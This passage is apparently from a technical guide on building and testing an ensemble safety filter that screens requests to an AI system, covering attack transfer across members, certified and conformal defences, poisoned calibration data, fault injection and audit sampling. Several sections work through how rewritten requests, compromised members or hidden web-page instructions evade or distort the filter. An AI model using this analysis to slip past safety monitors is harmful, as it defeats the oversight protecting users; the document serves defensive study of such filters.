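Jiang also proves that if corruption shifts every prediction by the same amount, no rule of this kind can remove it. Monitors that check for disagreement between the predictions can't detect it either. In the experiments, such monitors raised no alarm while the robot failed its task completely.

Attackers can often change the outputs of several ensemble members without access to all of them, because an attack built against one model may also work on another. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, attacked the networks in five-member image ensembles one at a time and measured the success rate across the whole ensemble. The attacks succeeded 60% of the time against an earlier type of ensemble and 46% of the time against one whose members had trained with different amounts of noise, so varied training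 reduced transfer but left much of it.

Suppose a rewritten request fools one member of the danger filter and has a 50% chance of fooling each of the other four. The attacker's chance of success depends on the deferral rule and on whether the other members fail together:

| Alarms needed to defer | Other four fail independently | Other four always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 50% |
| 2 | 31% | 50% |
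| 1 | 6% | 50% |

Requiring fewer alarms helps a lot in the middle column but not at all in the last one. The attacker can also try again, and even at 6% per attempt, eleven independent attempts give a slightly better than even chance of success. But every failed attempt goes to a reviewer, and repeated attempts are much easier to notice if reviewers can see the account's earlier deferrals.

### Lowering the threshold by a proven amount

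A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, including attacks no one has thought of yet. If the builders can prove that any change to a request within that limit moves each member's score by at most 0.05, then the mean, median and trimmed mean also move by at most 0.05. Lowering all five scores by 0.05 lowers each pooled score by exactly 0.05, and smaller reductions can't lower it further.

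If an attack can lower the combined score by at most 0.05, the builders can lower the conformal threshold by the same amount, for example from 0.12 to 0.07. Any dangerous request that scored at least 0.12 before the attack still scores at least 0.07 after it, so the limit on missed dangers holds, even if the attack lowers every member's score at once. With a logarithmic pool, the combined score can fall by more than any member's score does. Scores of 0.05 and 0.50 pool to 0.19, but lowering both by 0.05 takes the pooled score to 0.

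However, the system also defers every harmless request that scores between 0.07 and 0.12. If there are 250 of these a day, they alone exceed the reviewers' capacity of 200. The lower threshold also makes deferrals easier to force, since a change of 0.05 can now push a harmless request from 0.02 over the threshold.

Suppose the attacker also controls one member and can set its score to anything from 0 to 1. The table shows how far the attacker could lower the pooled score for the request about the neighbour's flat and raise it for the question about household cleaners.

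| | Mean before | Mean at worst | Median before | Median at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's flat | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Household cleaners | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

With a threshold of 0.30, the attacker can force the system to defer the cleaners question if it uses the mean, but not the median. The median's advantage depends on the honest members agreeing. If the scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the attacker can lower the median from 0.60 to 0, but the mean only from 0.43 to 0.24.

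A fixed reduction in the threshold no longer works well. For the mean, the reduction would have to be 0.24, which would push a threshold of 0.12 below zero, so the system would defer everything. For the median, the reduction could be as large as 1. The builders can instead calculate the worst-case pooled score for every dangerous calibration example and calibrate the threshold on those scores. For the median of five members, the worst case is the second-lowest score minus 0.05. The guarantee then holds for new dangerous requests under the same attack.

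Another option is to learn which members to trust. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (Wang, 2026) weights members by how much each improves the pooled decision on labelled data. In a test with hostile members, this rule missed 1.6% of positive cases, while the median and the trimmed mean missed more than 40%. Without hostile members, its advantage was small or absent. On card fraud, where about 1% of cases were positive, it missed 16.2%, compared with 15.4% for a majority vote. Learned weights also can't protect against a member that performs well until the day of the attack.

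The allowance of 0.05 limits the size of a change, which Jiang calls a *metric* limit. The allowance for one compromised member limits the number of corrupted inputs, which Jiang calls a *combinatorial* limit. Metric protection without a proof can fail under a stronger attack. In Jiang's study, training the robot's vision system to ignore small changes recovered 44% of the performance lost to a published attack. After Jiang strengthened the attack, the training recovered only 7.3%.

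### Where the bound comes from

*Randomized smoothing* is the most widely applicable way to prove such a limit, because it treats the model as a black box. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages the model's scores for them. Two nearby inputs produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so their average scores can't differ much.

For an image with a smoothed score of p, the score after an attack is at least

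Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where r is the size of the change, measured as the straight-line distance between the two images, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is twice r, a score of 0.12 can fall to 0.05 at worst. If σ equals r, it can fall to 0.01. More noise therefore gives a tighter bound, but it also makes the input harder for the members to read. The builders can smooth the pooled score directly, so that one calculation covers all five members.

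The other approaches require access to the model's internals. *Network verification* calculates limits on a network's output for every input within the allowed distance. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose design limits how much their output can change for a given change in input.

### Robust conformal methods and their cost

A robust conformal method combines such a bound with a calibration set, much as in the example where the threshold fell from 0.12 to 0.07. RSCP (randomly smoothed conformal prediction), introduced in 2021, smooths the scores and then shifts the threshold by r/σ on the scale of Φ⁻¹. Its original guarantee did not account for the error from estimating an average with a limited number of noisy copies. A later version, RSCP+, corrects for this error but often returns every possible label.

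*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) improved the bound with a method called CAS, which uses the whole distribution of the noisy scores, while RSCP uses only their average. CAS returned smaller sets than RSCP in all the paper's comparisons, and its advantage grew with the size of the allowed change. It can also do the slow calculations on the calibration examples in advance, so a new input needs only its ordinary smoothed score.

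In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues use network verification in their method, VRCP. They compare it with RSCP+ on CIFAR-10, aiming for prediction sets that contain the true class at least 90% of the time.

| Method | Coverage under attack | Average set size (of 10 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 87.8% | 1.7 |
| RSCP+ | 100% | 10 |
| RSCP+ with a learned adjustment | 98.3% | 8.4 |
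| VRCP, verifying each new image | 98.6% | 4.5 |
| VRCP, verifying the calibration images | 99.5% | 5.0 |

A set that contains all ten classes is useless, and the equivalent in a danger filter is deferring everything. VRCP's sets are much smaller, but still nearly three times as large as the ordinary ones. The attack in this test reduced ordinary coverage by only about 2 percentage points, so most of that increase guards against attacks worse than the one tested. The protection was more clearly worthwhile when Jeary and colleagues predicted the rewards of simulated agents. In one task, the strongest attack cut ordinary coverage to 74.5%, while VRCP kept coverage at 96.6% or higher with intervals about 1.7 times as wide.

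Verification took about 0.5 seconds per image for the CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds for a larger one, compared with 0.09 seconds for smoothing. Jeary and colleagues say that for large networks, exact verification is infeasible and approximate verification gives bounds too loose to be useful. This rules out verification for any large language models in the ensemble.

Smoothing now takes much less computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each input. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) got smaller sets on CIFAR-10 with as few as 150 copies by recording only whether each noisy score passed a threshold. The method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy. With five members and 10,000 requests a day, 10,000 copies per input would require 500 million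 model calls a day, 150 copies would require 7.5 million, and one copy would require 50,000, the same as with no protection.

### Poisoned calibration data

If calibration examples come from user reports or other outside sources, an attacker may be able to alter them. In the earlier calibration set of 99 dangerous requests, the lowest scores were 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.16, and the threshold for a 5% limit was the fifth lowest, 0.11. If an attacker replaces the two lowest-scoring examples with requests that score 0.90, the threshold rises to at least 0.16, and the system misses more dangerous requests.

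Builders who assume that at most two examples are corrupt can use the third-lowest score as the threshold instead of the fifth-lowest. After the attack, that score is 0.11, the same as the fifth-lowest score before the attack. In general, if an attacker changes m examples, the (k − m)-th lowest score of the corrupted set is never above the k-th lowest score of the clean set. If no one has tampered with the data, the third-lowest score is 0.08, and the system defers some decisions unnecessarily. With this calibration set, the method can tolerate up to four corrupt examples. To protect against five, the builders would have to defer everything or collect more data.

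Zargarbashi and colleagues solve the general problem, in which an attacker can change a limited number of labels or make limited changes to the inputs. They tested their method against corrupted labels on CIFAR-10, using calibration sets of only 100 to 150 images.

| Labels changed | Ordinary coverage | Protected coverage | Average size of protected sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
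| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 |

Even one bad label had a measurable effect, and protecting against it made the prediction sets only slightly larger. The increase was similarly small when protecting against small changes to three of the calibration images, with an average prediction set size of about 1.8. When the attacker could change all the calibration images, the average rose to between 3.2 and 7.3, depending on the size of the changes. The builders can combine this protection with protection against evasion.

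### Calibrating on attacked examples

A simpler approach is to attack the calibration examples before setting the threshold. If the builders use an attack of the same kind and strength as the system will later face, the calibration and test examples are exchangeable again. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) examined attacks of different strengths in calibration and testing, and found that coverage rises with the strength used in calibration. With a suitable calibration strength, coverage stayed between 88% and 92%, close to the 90% target, over a range of attack strengths at test time.

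The builders still have to guess roughly how strong the attacks will be. Calibrating for stronger attacks moves the whole range upward, which may make the system needlessly cautious against weak ones. The experiments also used an attack that takes only one step along the gradient. The re-evaluation of CrossMax showed that results can be very different when an attacker searches harder, so coverage against a determined attacker may be lower than these figures.

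Qian and Xing also found that *adversarial training*, which trains the model on attacked examples, made the prediction sets considerably smaller under attack. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites an earlier finding that such training generally makes a model less certain and enlarges the sets even for unattacked inputs. Adversarial training may therefore shorten the queue during an attack but lengthen it the rest of the time. Nearly all traffic in a danger filter is ordinary, so the builders should measure how much the queue grows on ordinary traffic before they adopt adversarial training.

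### Smoothing a whole ensemble

Sadig and colleagues' system, CEAR, applies randomized smoothing to an ensemble of five image classifiers. The ensemble classifies many noisy copies of an image. If it gives the same class to at least a share P of them, and P is above one half, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(P)

can alter the smoothed result. With σ = 1 and P = 0.90, this radius is 1.28. If P is not reliably above one half, the system abstains. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 1 would allow an attacker to change every colour value in the image by about 4.6 of its 255 levels.

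Sadig and colleagues compared two ways of pooling the members' probabilities, the geometric median and an average that gives more weight to members with better certified accuracy on validation data. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a radius of at least the stated size. The table shows certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, with members trained on either the same amount of noise or varied amounts.

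| Radius | One network | Same noise, geometric median | Same noise, weighted | Varied noise, geometric median | Varied noise, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 47% | 47% | 46% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 27% | 26% | 29% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 11% | 16% | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 11% | 8% | 12% | 15% |

Sadig and colleagues conclude that the geometric median is better for small radii, where the members are confident, and weighting is better for large ones. With less noise (σ = 0.25), the geometric median had the best result at a radius of 0.5, with 51%. But the table suggests that training matters at least as much as the radius. At every radius, the geometric median did at least as well as weighting when the members trained with the same noise, but worse when the noise varied. A plausible reason is that varied training makes some members weaker, and weighting can correct for this.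 Results on the other datasets were mixed.

The paper also describes its method inconsistently. It defines the geometric median correctly, but its discussion of the computation required describes an average of log-probabilities, which is a different rule. The benefit of the geometric median is therefore less certain than the benefit of using any ensemble. An ensemble gains a few percentage points but takes about five times the computing time. Even the best system in the table could certify only 20% of images at a radius of 1. The certificate also covers only changes to the image, so it doesn't protect against a compromised ensemble member.

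### Requests written in language

The certified results for images apply only to changes within a set distance of the original. Researchers have settled on limits such as 8 levels per colour value because they expect changes that small not to alter what a person sees. This is only approximately true. When Fort showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked images and a short list of classes, the audience chose the same wrong classes as the model.

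There is no agreed limit for measuring how much an attacker can change a text. Changing "unsafe to mix" to "safe to mix" removes two letters and reverses the meaning, while a request rewritten as a scene in a novel may be for the same thing but share almost no words with the original. A limit on the number of changed characters or words would therefore include requests that mean something else and exclude the rewriting that attackers use. The smoothing bounds of Zargarbashi and colleagues also apply to discrete data, where changes are measured by the number of items added and deleted, and the researchers tested this on graphs. A similar bound for text could protect against deliberate misspellings, but not against the same request under a new pretext.

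A guarantee also covers only the kind of change it was designed for. In a preliminary trial, Qian and Xing found that RSCP did not keep its coverage when an attacker could change every colour value in an image by up to 8 levels. RSCP's guarantee applies only when the total distance between the original and changed images is limited, and small changes to every value can add up to a large distance. Similarly, a guarantee for misspellings would fail against paraphrases.

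The combinatorial guarantees also apply to language, because they are based on counting corrupted members or examples and don't require a measure of distance between inputs. A median of five danger scores tolerates one compromised language model under the same conditions as one compromised image classifier, and the third-lowest calibration score tolerates two corrupt examples, whether they are pictures or messages. But the most likely attack is a rewritten request, which reaches every member at once, so these guarantees don't help against it.

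Calibrating on attacked examples doesn't need a distance either. The builders can have people or models rewrite the 99 dangerous requests to avoid detection, then set the threshold on the rewritten versions. The 5% limit then applies to new requests only if attackers rewrite them in the same ways. Attackers have every reason to look for other ways, so the builders have to keep adding newly discovered attacks to the calibration set.

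Giving the members different evidence may reduce ordinary shared errors, and should also make it harder for one piece of text to move all the scores together. For an agent that reads web pages, one member could see only the user's original instruction and the agent's proposed action, so that instructions hidden in a page never reach that member directly.

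## Testing the system before and during use

The builders have several pooling rules, an optional disagreement term and two ways to set the threshold. They can compare these methods fairly by giving each one the same members' scores and the same number of reviews, then counting the dangerous requests it misses.

### A fair comparison

The full comparison covers five pooling rules: the mean, median, trimmed mean, second-highest score and maximum. Each rule runs with and without the disagreement term, and with an ordinary or a conformal threshold, which makes 20 methods. Four test conditions bring the total to 80 results. The steps are:

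1. Fix the five members and save their scores for every test request, so that all the methods work from the same numbers.
2. Use one set of labelled requests to fit the disagreement term, another to set thresholds and a third only for testing.
3. Prepare the four conditions: new requests from the calibration period, requests from a later month or a new market, dangerous requests rewritten by attackers who know the method, and familiar requests with one member's scores replaced. Attackers get the same number of attempts against each method.
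4. Set each method's threshold so that it defers 2% of that condition's ordinary traffic, and compare the missed-danger rates.
5. Set the thresholds again from the calibration data, leave them unchanged in all four conditions, and report both the missed-danger rate and the deferral rate.

Step 5 is needed because step 4 cannot compare ordinary thresholds with conformal ones. If a method must defer exactly 2% of requests, that figure determines the threshold, regardless of how the builders would otherwise have chosen it.

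With 300 dangerous test requests, a measured missed-danger rate of 10% has a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 14%, so most methods will look alike. Counting the requests on which two methods differ is more informative. If one method catches 12 dangers that the other misses, and the other catches 3 that the first misses, two equally good methods would have a 3.5% chance of producing a split at least that uneven. The builders should choose the main comparisons in advance, since some of the 80 results will look good by chance.

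No published study seems to cover this whole comparison. The table combines partial evidence with what follows from the rules themselves.

| | Familiar inputs | Shifted inputs | Adaptive attacks | One faulty member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Hard to beat in forecasting | Ranking got much worse in a test on comments | A few very low scores can be enough | Can force deferrals |
| Median | Often close to the mean, but drops lone warnings | No direct test | Attacker must fool three of five | Little effect if the others agree |
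| Trimmed mean | Often close to the mean | No direct test | Depends on the middle three scores | Little effect if the others agree |
| Second-highest | No direct test | No direct test | Attacker must fool four of five | Cannot force a deferral alone |
| Maximum | No direct test | No direct test | Attacker must fool all five | Can force every deferral |
| Adding disagreement | Mixed results | Weak alone in a simulation | No help if all scores fall together | Can reveal the odd score |
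| Conformal threshold | Limit holds on average | Limit can fail | Limit can fail | Limit can fail if the fault starts after calibration |

The attack column makes the maximum look better than it is, because the maximum needs a higher threshold than the median to produce the same deferral rate. Each member's score is easier to push below that higher threshold.

### What the closest studies tested

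*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to this protocol. The researchers trained models to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites. Simulated moderators reviewed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments and made no mistakes. The study had no attacks, faulty ensemble members or conformal thresholds, and its ensembles used only the mean.

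On Wikipedia, a single model had an AUROC of 0.973 and an ensemble of ten had 0.974. On the news sites, the scores fell to 0.780 and 0.785, so averaging ten similar models did little to offset the drop. A training objective that put more weight on difficult examples helped more, raising the single model's score to 0.801.

Kivlichan and colleagues also compared two ways to choose comments for review. One took the comments with the highest probability p of being toxic, and the other took those with the highest p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5. The second gave the combined system a higher AUROC at every review rate. Both methods rank scores below 0.5 in the same order, so they differ only in how they treat higher scores. In the study, the model classified the comments that no one reviewed, so it could handle obviously toxic ones itself. A danger filter could use the second method only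 if it automatically refused obviously dangerous requests.

Like the entropy of the average, p(1 − p) doesn't measure disagreement between members. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tested a rule that used the variance of a model's scores to decide when to pay for more judgments from a larger model. On a limited budget, the rule raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while asking a small model eight times reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the baseline cost. A disagreement term is therefore worth adding only if it improves accuracy more than spending the same money on more scores.

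Evidence on whether to use the mean or the median is also incomplete. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark with three AI judges, found that a weighted mean of their scores matched human judgments better than majority votes did. *DLawBench* compared the mean and median on 168,383 sets of three scores. On its two most subjective measures, switching between them would have changed more than half the results by over 0.05, so the choice matters, but the comparison doesn't show which rule is more accurate.

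*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) reports that standard ensembles often fail to generalise beyond their training data. It proposes a pooling method for this problem and tests it on data that include the same news comments. *probly* (2026) found no single best uncertainty method across three kinds of task, but ensembles of separately trained networks were consistently among the best.

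Conformal thresholds behaved as the theory predicts in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. On familiar data, the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of true values on every dataset. Coverage fell under mild shift and collapsed under severe shift. Conformal methods also may not much improve the ranking of inputs by uncertainty. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) turned conformal results into uncertainty scores. In two settings where one of these scores beat plain probabilities at choosing which inputs to reject, the average accuracy gains were only 0.08 and 0.68 percentage points.

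### Breaking one member on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately damaging part of a system to see what happens. For the danger filter, the builders can set one member's scores to 0, set them to 1, or shuffle them among the requests. They should repeat this for each member and report the worst result.

At a fixed deferral rate, the effect of a constant score follows directly from the pooling rule:

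| Rule | One member stuck at 1 | One member stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Ranks by the mean of the other four | Ranks by the mean of the other four |
| Median | Uses the second-highest of the other four | Uses the third-highest of the other four |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the lowest of the other four | Drops the highest of the other four |
| Second-highest | Uses the highest of the other four | Uses the second-highest of the other four |
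| Maximum | Every request ties at 1 | Uses the highest of the other four |

The mean does well here because the stuck score adds the same amount to every average. It does worse in step 5, where the threshold is fixed and a member stuck at 1 can raise every request's average above it.

In *Silent Blindness*, Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues (2026) injected faults into simulated hardware that detects malware. They called a fault critical if it reduced the share of malware caught by at least 5 percentage points. Ensembles of ten members with equal votes had a smaller share of critical faults than single detectors in 26 of 27 comparisons. Ensembles with unequal votes did worse than single detectors in two comparisons, because a fault in a heavily weighted member can still change the result. This supports giving members equal votes, but it may not apply to systems that average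 the members' scores instead of counting votes.

About 70% of the faults in tree-based detectors changed both the share of malware caught and the false-alarm rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, so checking the detector's output would not reveal them. Robust pooling can also hide faults, because a median can keep working after one member fails, and the builders may not notice until a second one does. A member whose scores have been shuffled is especially hard to spot, because the average and spread of its scores stay the same.

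Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues also give a formula for the number of labelled examples needed to detect a change of size ε in a rate p:

n ≈ 7.8 p(1 − p) / ε².

The builders would need about 280 dangerous requests to detect a fall from 90% to 85% in the share the system catches. Collecting that many would take four weeks of traffic if someone found every dangerous request in it. A faster check is to send a fixed set of known dangerous and harmless requests through every model each day and compare each score with its usual value.

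### Risk–coverage curves

Researchers often summarise a system's performance across all deferral rates with the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error rate on answered inputs, averaged over every share of inputs the system could answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that this area estimates the expected error rate if someone picks the share to answer uniformly at random. Deferring 60% of requests therefore counts as much as deferring 2%, although no review team could handle 6,000 out of 10,000 requests a day.

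In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) also found that a few confident errors can dominate the area under the risk-coverage curve, because one such error produces a very high error rate when the system answers only a few inputs. In one of their examples, many of the images behind these errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. They propose *generalized risk*, which divides the number of errors on answered inputs by the total number of inputs. When they compared 13 confidence measures, using generalized risk to compute the area changed the top three measures on five of six datasets.

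In the danger filter, generalized risk is the base rate multiplied by the missed-danger rate, so the area under its curve is the base rate multiplied by the average missed-danger rate over all deferral rates. Although this area is a better measure, it can still hide a failure at a 2% deferral rate.

Suppose two methods rank the same 10,000 requests from most to least suspicious. Method A puts nine of the ten dangerous requests at ranks 20, 40, 60 and so on up to 180, and the tenth at rank 5,100. Method B puts all ten at ranks 375, 425, 475 and so on up to 825.

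| Deferral rate | Dangers missed by A | Dangers missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 5% | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 10% | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 60% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average over all rates | 6% | 6% |

The averages are equal because both sets of ranks add up to 6,000. But at the deferral rate the reviewers can handle, A misses 10% of dangers and B misses all of them. The ordinary area is even more misleading, because it is about 30% larger for A, which makes B look better.

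The builders should report the missed-danger rate at a 2% deferral rate, along with the average over a realistic range of deferral rates. From 1% to 3%, A misses 20% on average and B still misses 100%. Traub and colleagues suggest using such a partial area when some deferral rates are irrelevant. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the full area and the error rates when the system answers 80% and 90% of inputs. This is better than reporting the area alone, but the system is still deferring 10% to 20% of inputs at those points.

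Averaging results over all the steps of a task can also hide failures. When Lin and colleagues tested AI agents on tasks of up to 50 steps, the combined results hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task. Builders of agents should therefore report early and late steps separately.

### A medical test of abstention

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, presented at the language technology conference EACL 2026) tested whether models decline to answer medical questions when they should, using about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from each of the MedQA and AMBOSS collections. The models included four of OpenAI's GPT models and open Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. All are older than today's leading models.

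Machcha and colleagues used four versions of each question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with a key fact removed, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1-mini chose and removed the fact. They did not search for wording that would fool a particular model, though they call the changes adversarial. They measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets with a 90% coverage target, using 30% of the data for calibration.

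Giving models the option to abstain increased both uncertainty and abstention more than removing a key fact did. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. However, at least some of the measured increase in uncertainty may come from the longer list of answers, because the prediction set can include the added option. With step-by-step prompts on AMBOSS, the average set for GPT-4o mini grew from 5.71 to 6.71 answers when the option was added.

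The option to abstain also didn't make most models abstain reliably. GPT-4.1 never abstained on AMBOSS questions that lacked a key fact and offered the option, even though its accuracy fell from 82% to 65%. By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 56% of the intact questions, and its accuracy fell from 46% to 25%.

People checked a small sample of Qwen models' answers to questions with a fact removed, and judged that abstaining was right in 38 of 49 cases. The models abstained in 5 of those 38 cases and in 2 of the other 11. Builders can easily give each model in a danger filter an explicit "cannot tell" option, but they should test whether the models use it. They can remove the decisive detail from labelled requests and count how often each model chooses that option.

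### Auditing what the system answered

To find missed dangers once the system is in use, people have to check a random sample of the requests it answered. If a fraction p of all answered requests are dangerous, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% at n = 2,995. So if people check about 3,000 requests and find no dangerous ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of answered requests are dangerous.

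A 0.1% limit is too loose for the running example. The system answers 9,791 requests a day, so the limit would allow about ten missed dangers a day, which is as many dangerous requests as arrive in total. Showing that the rate is below 0.01%, or about one missed danger a day, takes about 30,000 audits with none found. The builders should also plan for finding some. If they find one danger in the first 3,000 audits, they need about 4,700 audits in total, with no further finds, to support the 0.1% limit.

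A low rate of violations among unflagged items can still mean many misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) checked 400 Reddit comments that its classifiers had scored low and found that about 1.25% broke a rule, which it describes as a low false negative rate. With 400 comments, the 95% interval is about 0.4% to 2.9%. In the danger filter, a rate of 1.25% among answered requests would mean 122 missed dangers a day.

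### Weighting the audits

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) shows in simulations that *stratified sampling* can reduce the cost of audits. The builders divide the answered requests into groups by score and check a larger share of the requests in the more suspicious groups. Each audited request counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection, so a request with a 1-in-20 chance counts as 20.

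Suppose the system answers 294,000 requests in a month and catches 270 dangerous ones.

| Group | Requests answered | Chance of an audit | Audits | Weight of each audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 24,000 | 1 in 20 | 1,200 | 20 |
| Low scores | 270,000 | 1 in 150 | 1,800 | 150 |

If the audits find one danger and it is just below the threshold, the estimate is 20 missed dangers. The missed-danger rate is then 20 / (20 + 270), or 7%. Without weights, finding one danger in 3,000 audits would give an estimate of 98 missed dangers and a rate of 27%.

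The estimate is still fragile. Finding one more missed danger among the low scores would add 150 to the estimated total and raise the rate to 39%. Even if 1,800 audits found none in that group, it could still contain about 450. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) had this problem when it estimated a failure rate of 0.003% from very few failures with uneven weights. The paper warns that its margin of error was probably too small, because the sample may have missed rare failures with large weights.

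*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest runs every day. The system is more likely to sample content with many views or a high risk score, but every item has some chance of selection. The weights could not correct the estimate if some items had no chance of selection. The builders should record each request's chance of selection when they draw the sample, and use the same weights if they later add the labels to the calibration set.

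Dobi and colleagues label items with language models, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. But when only 0.1% of items break a rule, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest roughly doubles the estimated rate of violations. If the true rate is 0.01%, as it is among the filter's answered requests, the same labelling error makes the estimate about 11 times too high. People should therefore recheck every danger that a model finds in an audit, as well as a random sample of the items it labels "harmless", to help reveal dangers it missed.

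### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The deferral rate falls but traffic looks unchanged | A member is stuck at 0, an update lowered the scores, or attackers found new wording | Run the known test requests through each member, undo recent updates and audit recent answers |
| One member dissents constantly | A fault, a different scale or policy, or a danger that only this member recognises | Label a sample of its lone alarms before removing or recalibrating it |
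| One member returns only a few different scores | A frozen model, or software that records errors as ordinary scores | Check its raw outputs and treat unreadable answers as missing |
| Audits find dangers that every member scored low | A blind spot that the members share | Search past traffic for similar requests, recalibrate and add a member that sees different evidence |
| The queue grows but reviewers confirm no more dangers | Forced deferrals, a member stuck at 1, or a new kind of harmless request | Break down deferrals by account and member, and limit deferrals per account |
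| Reviewers decide faster and confirm fewer dangers | Fatigue, or fewer dangerous requests | Add known cases to the queue and reduce its length if reviewers miss them |
| The system often defers one group of users, with few dangers confirmed | Misread dialect, or deliberate manipulation of uncertainty to deny service, which Rabanser shows is possible | Compare predicted and confirmed danger rates for that group |
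| The audit estimate suddenly rises | A real change, labelling errors, or one find with a large weight | Relabel the same requests and have experts check the finds with the largest weights |
| One account sends many versions of a deferred request | An attacker is looking for wording that passes | Show reviewers the account's history and audit the versions that the system answered |
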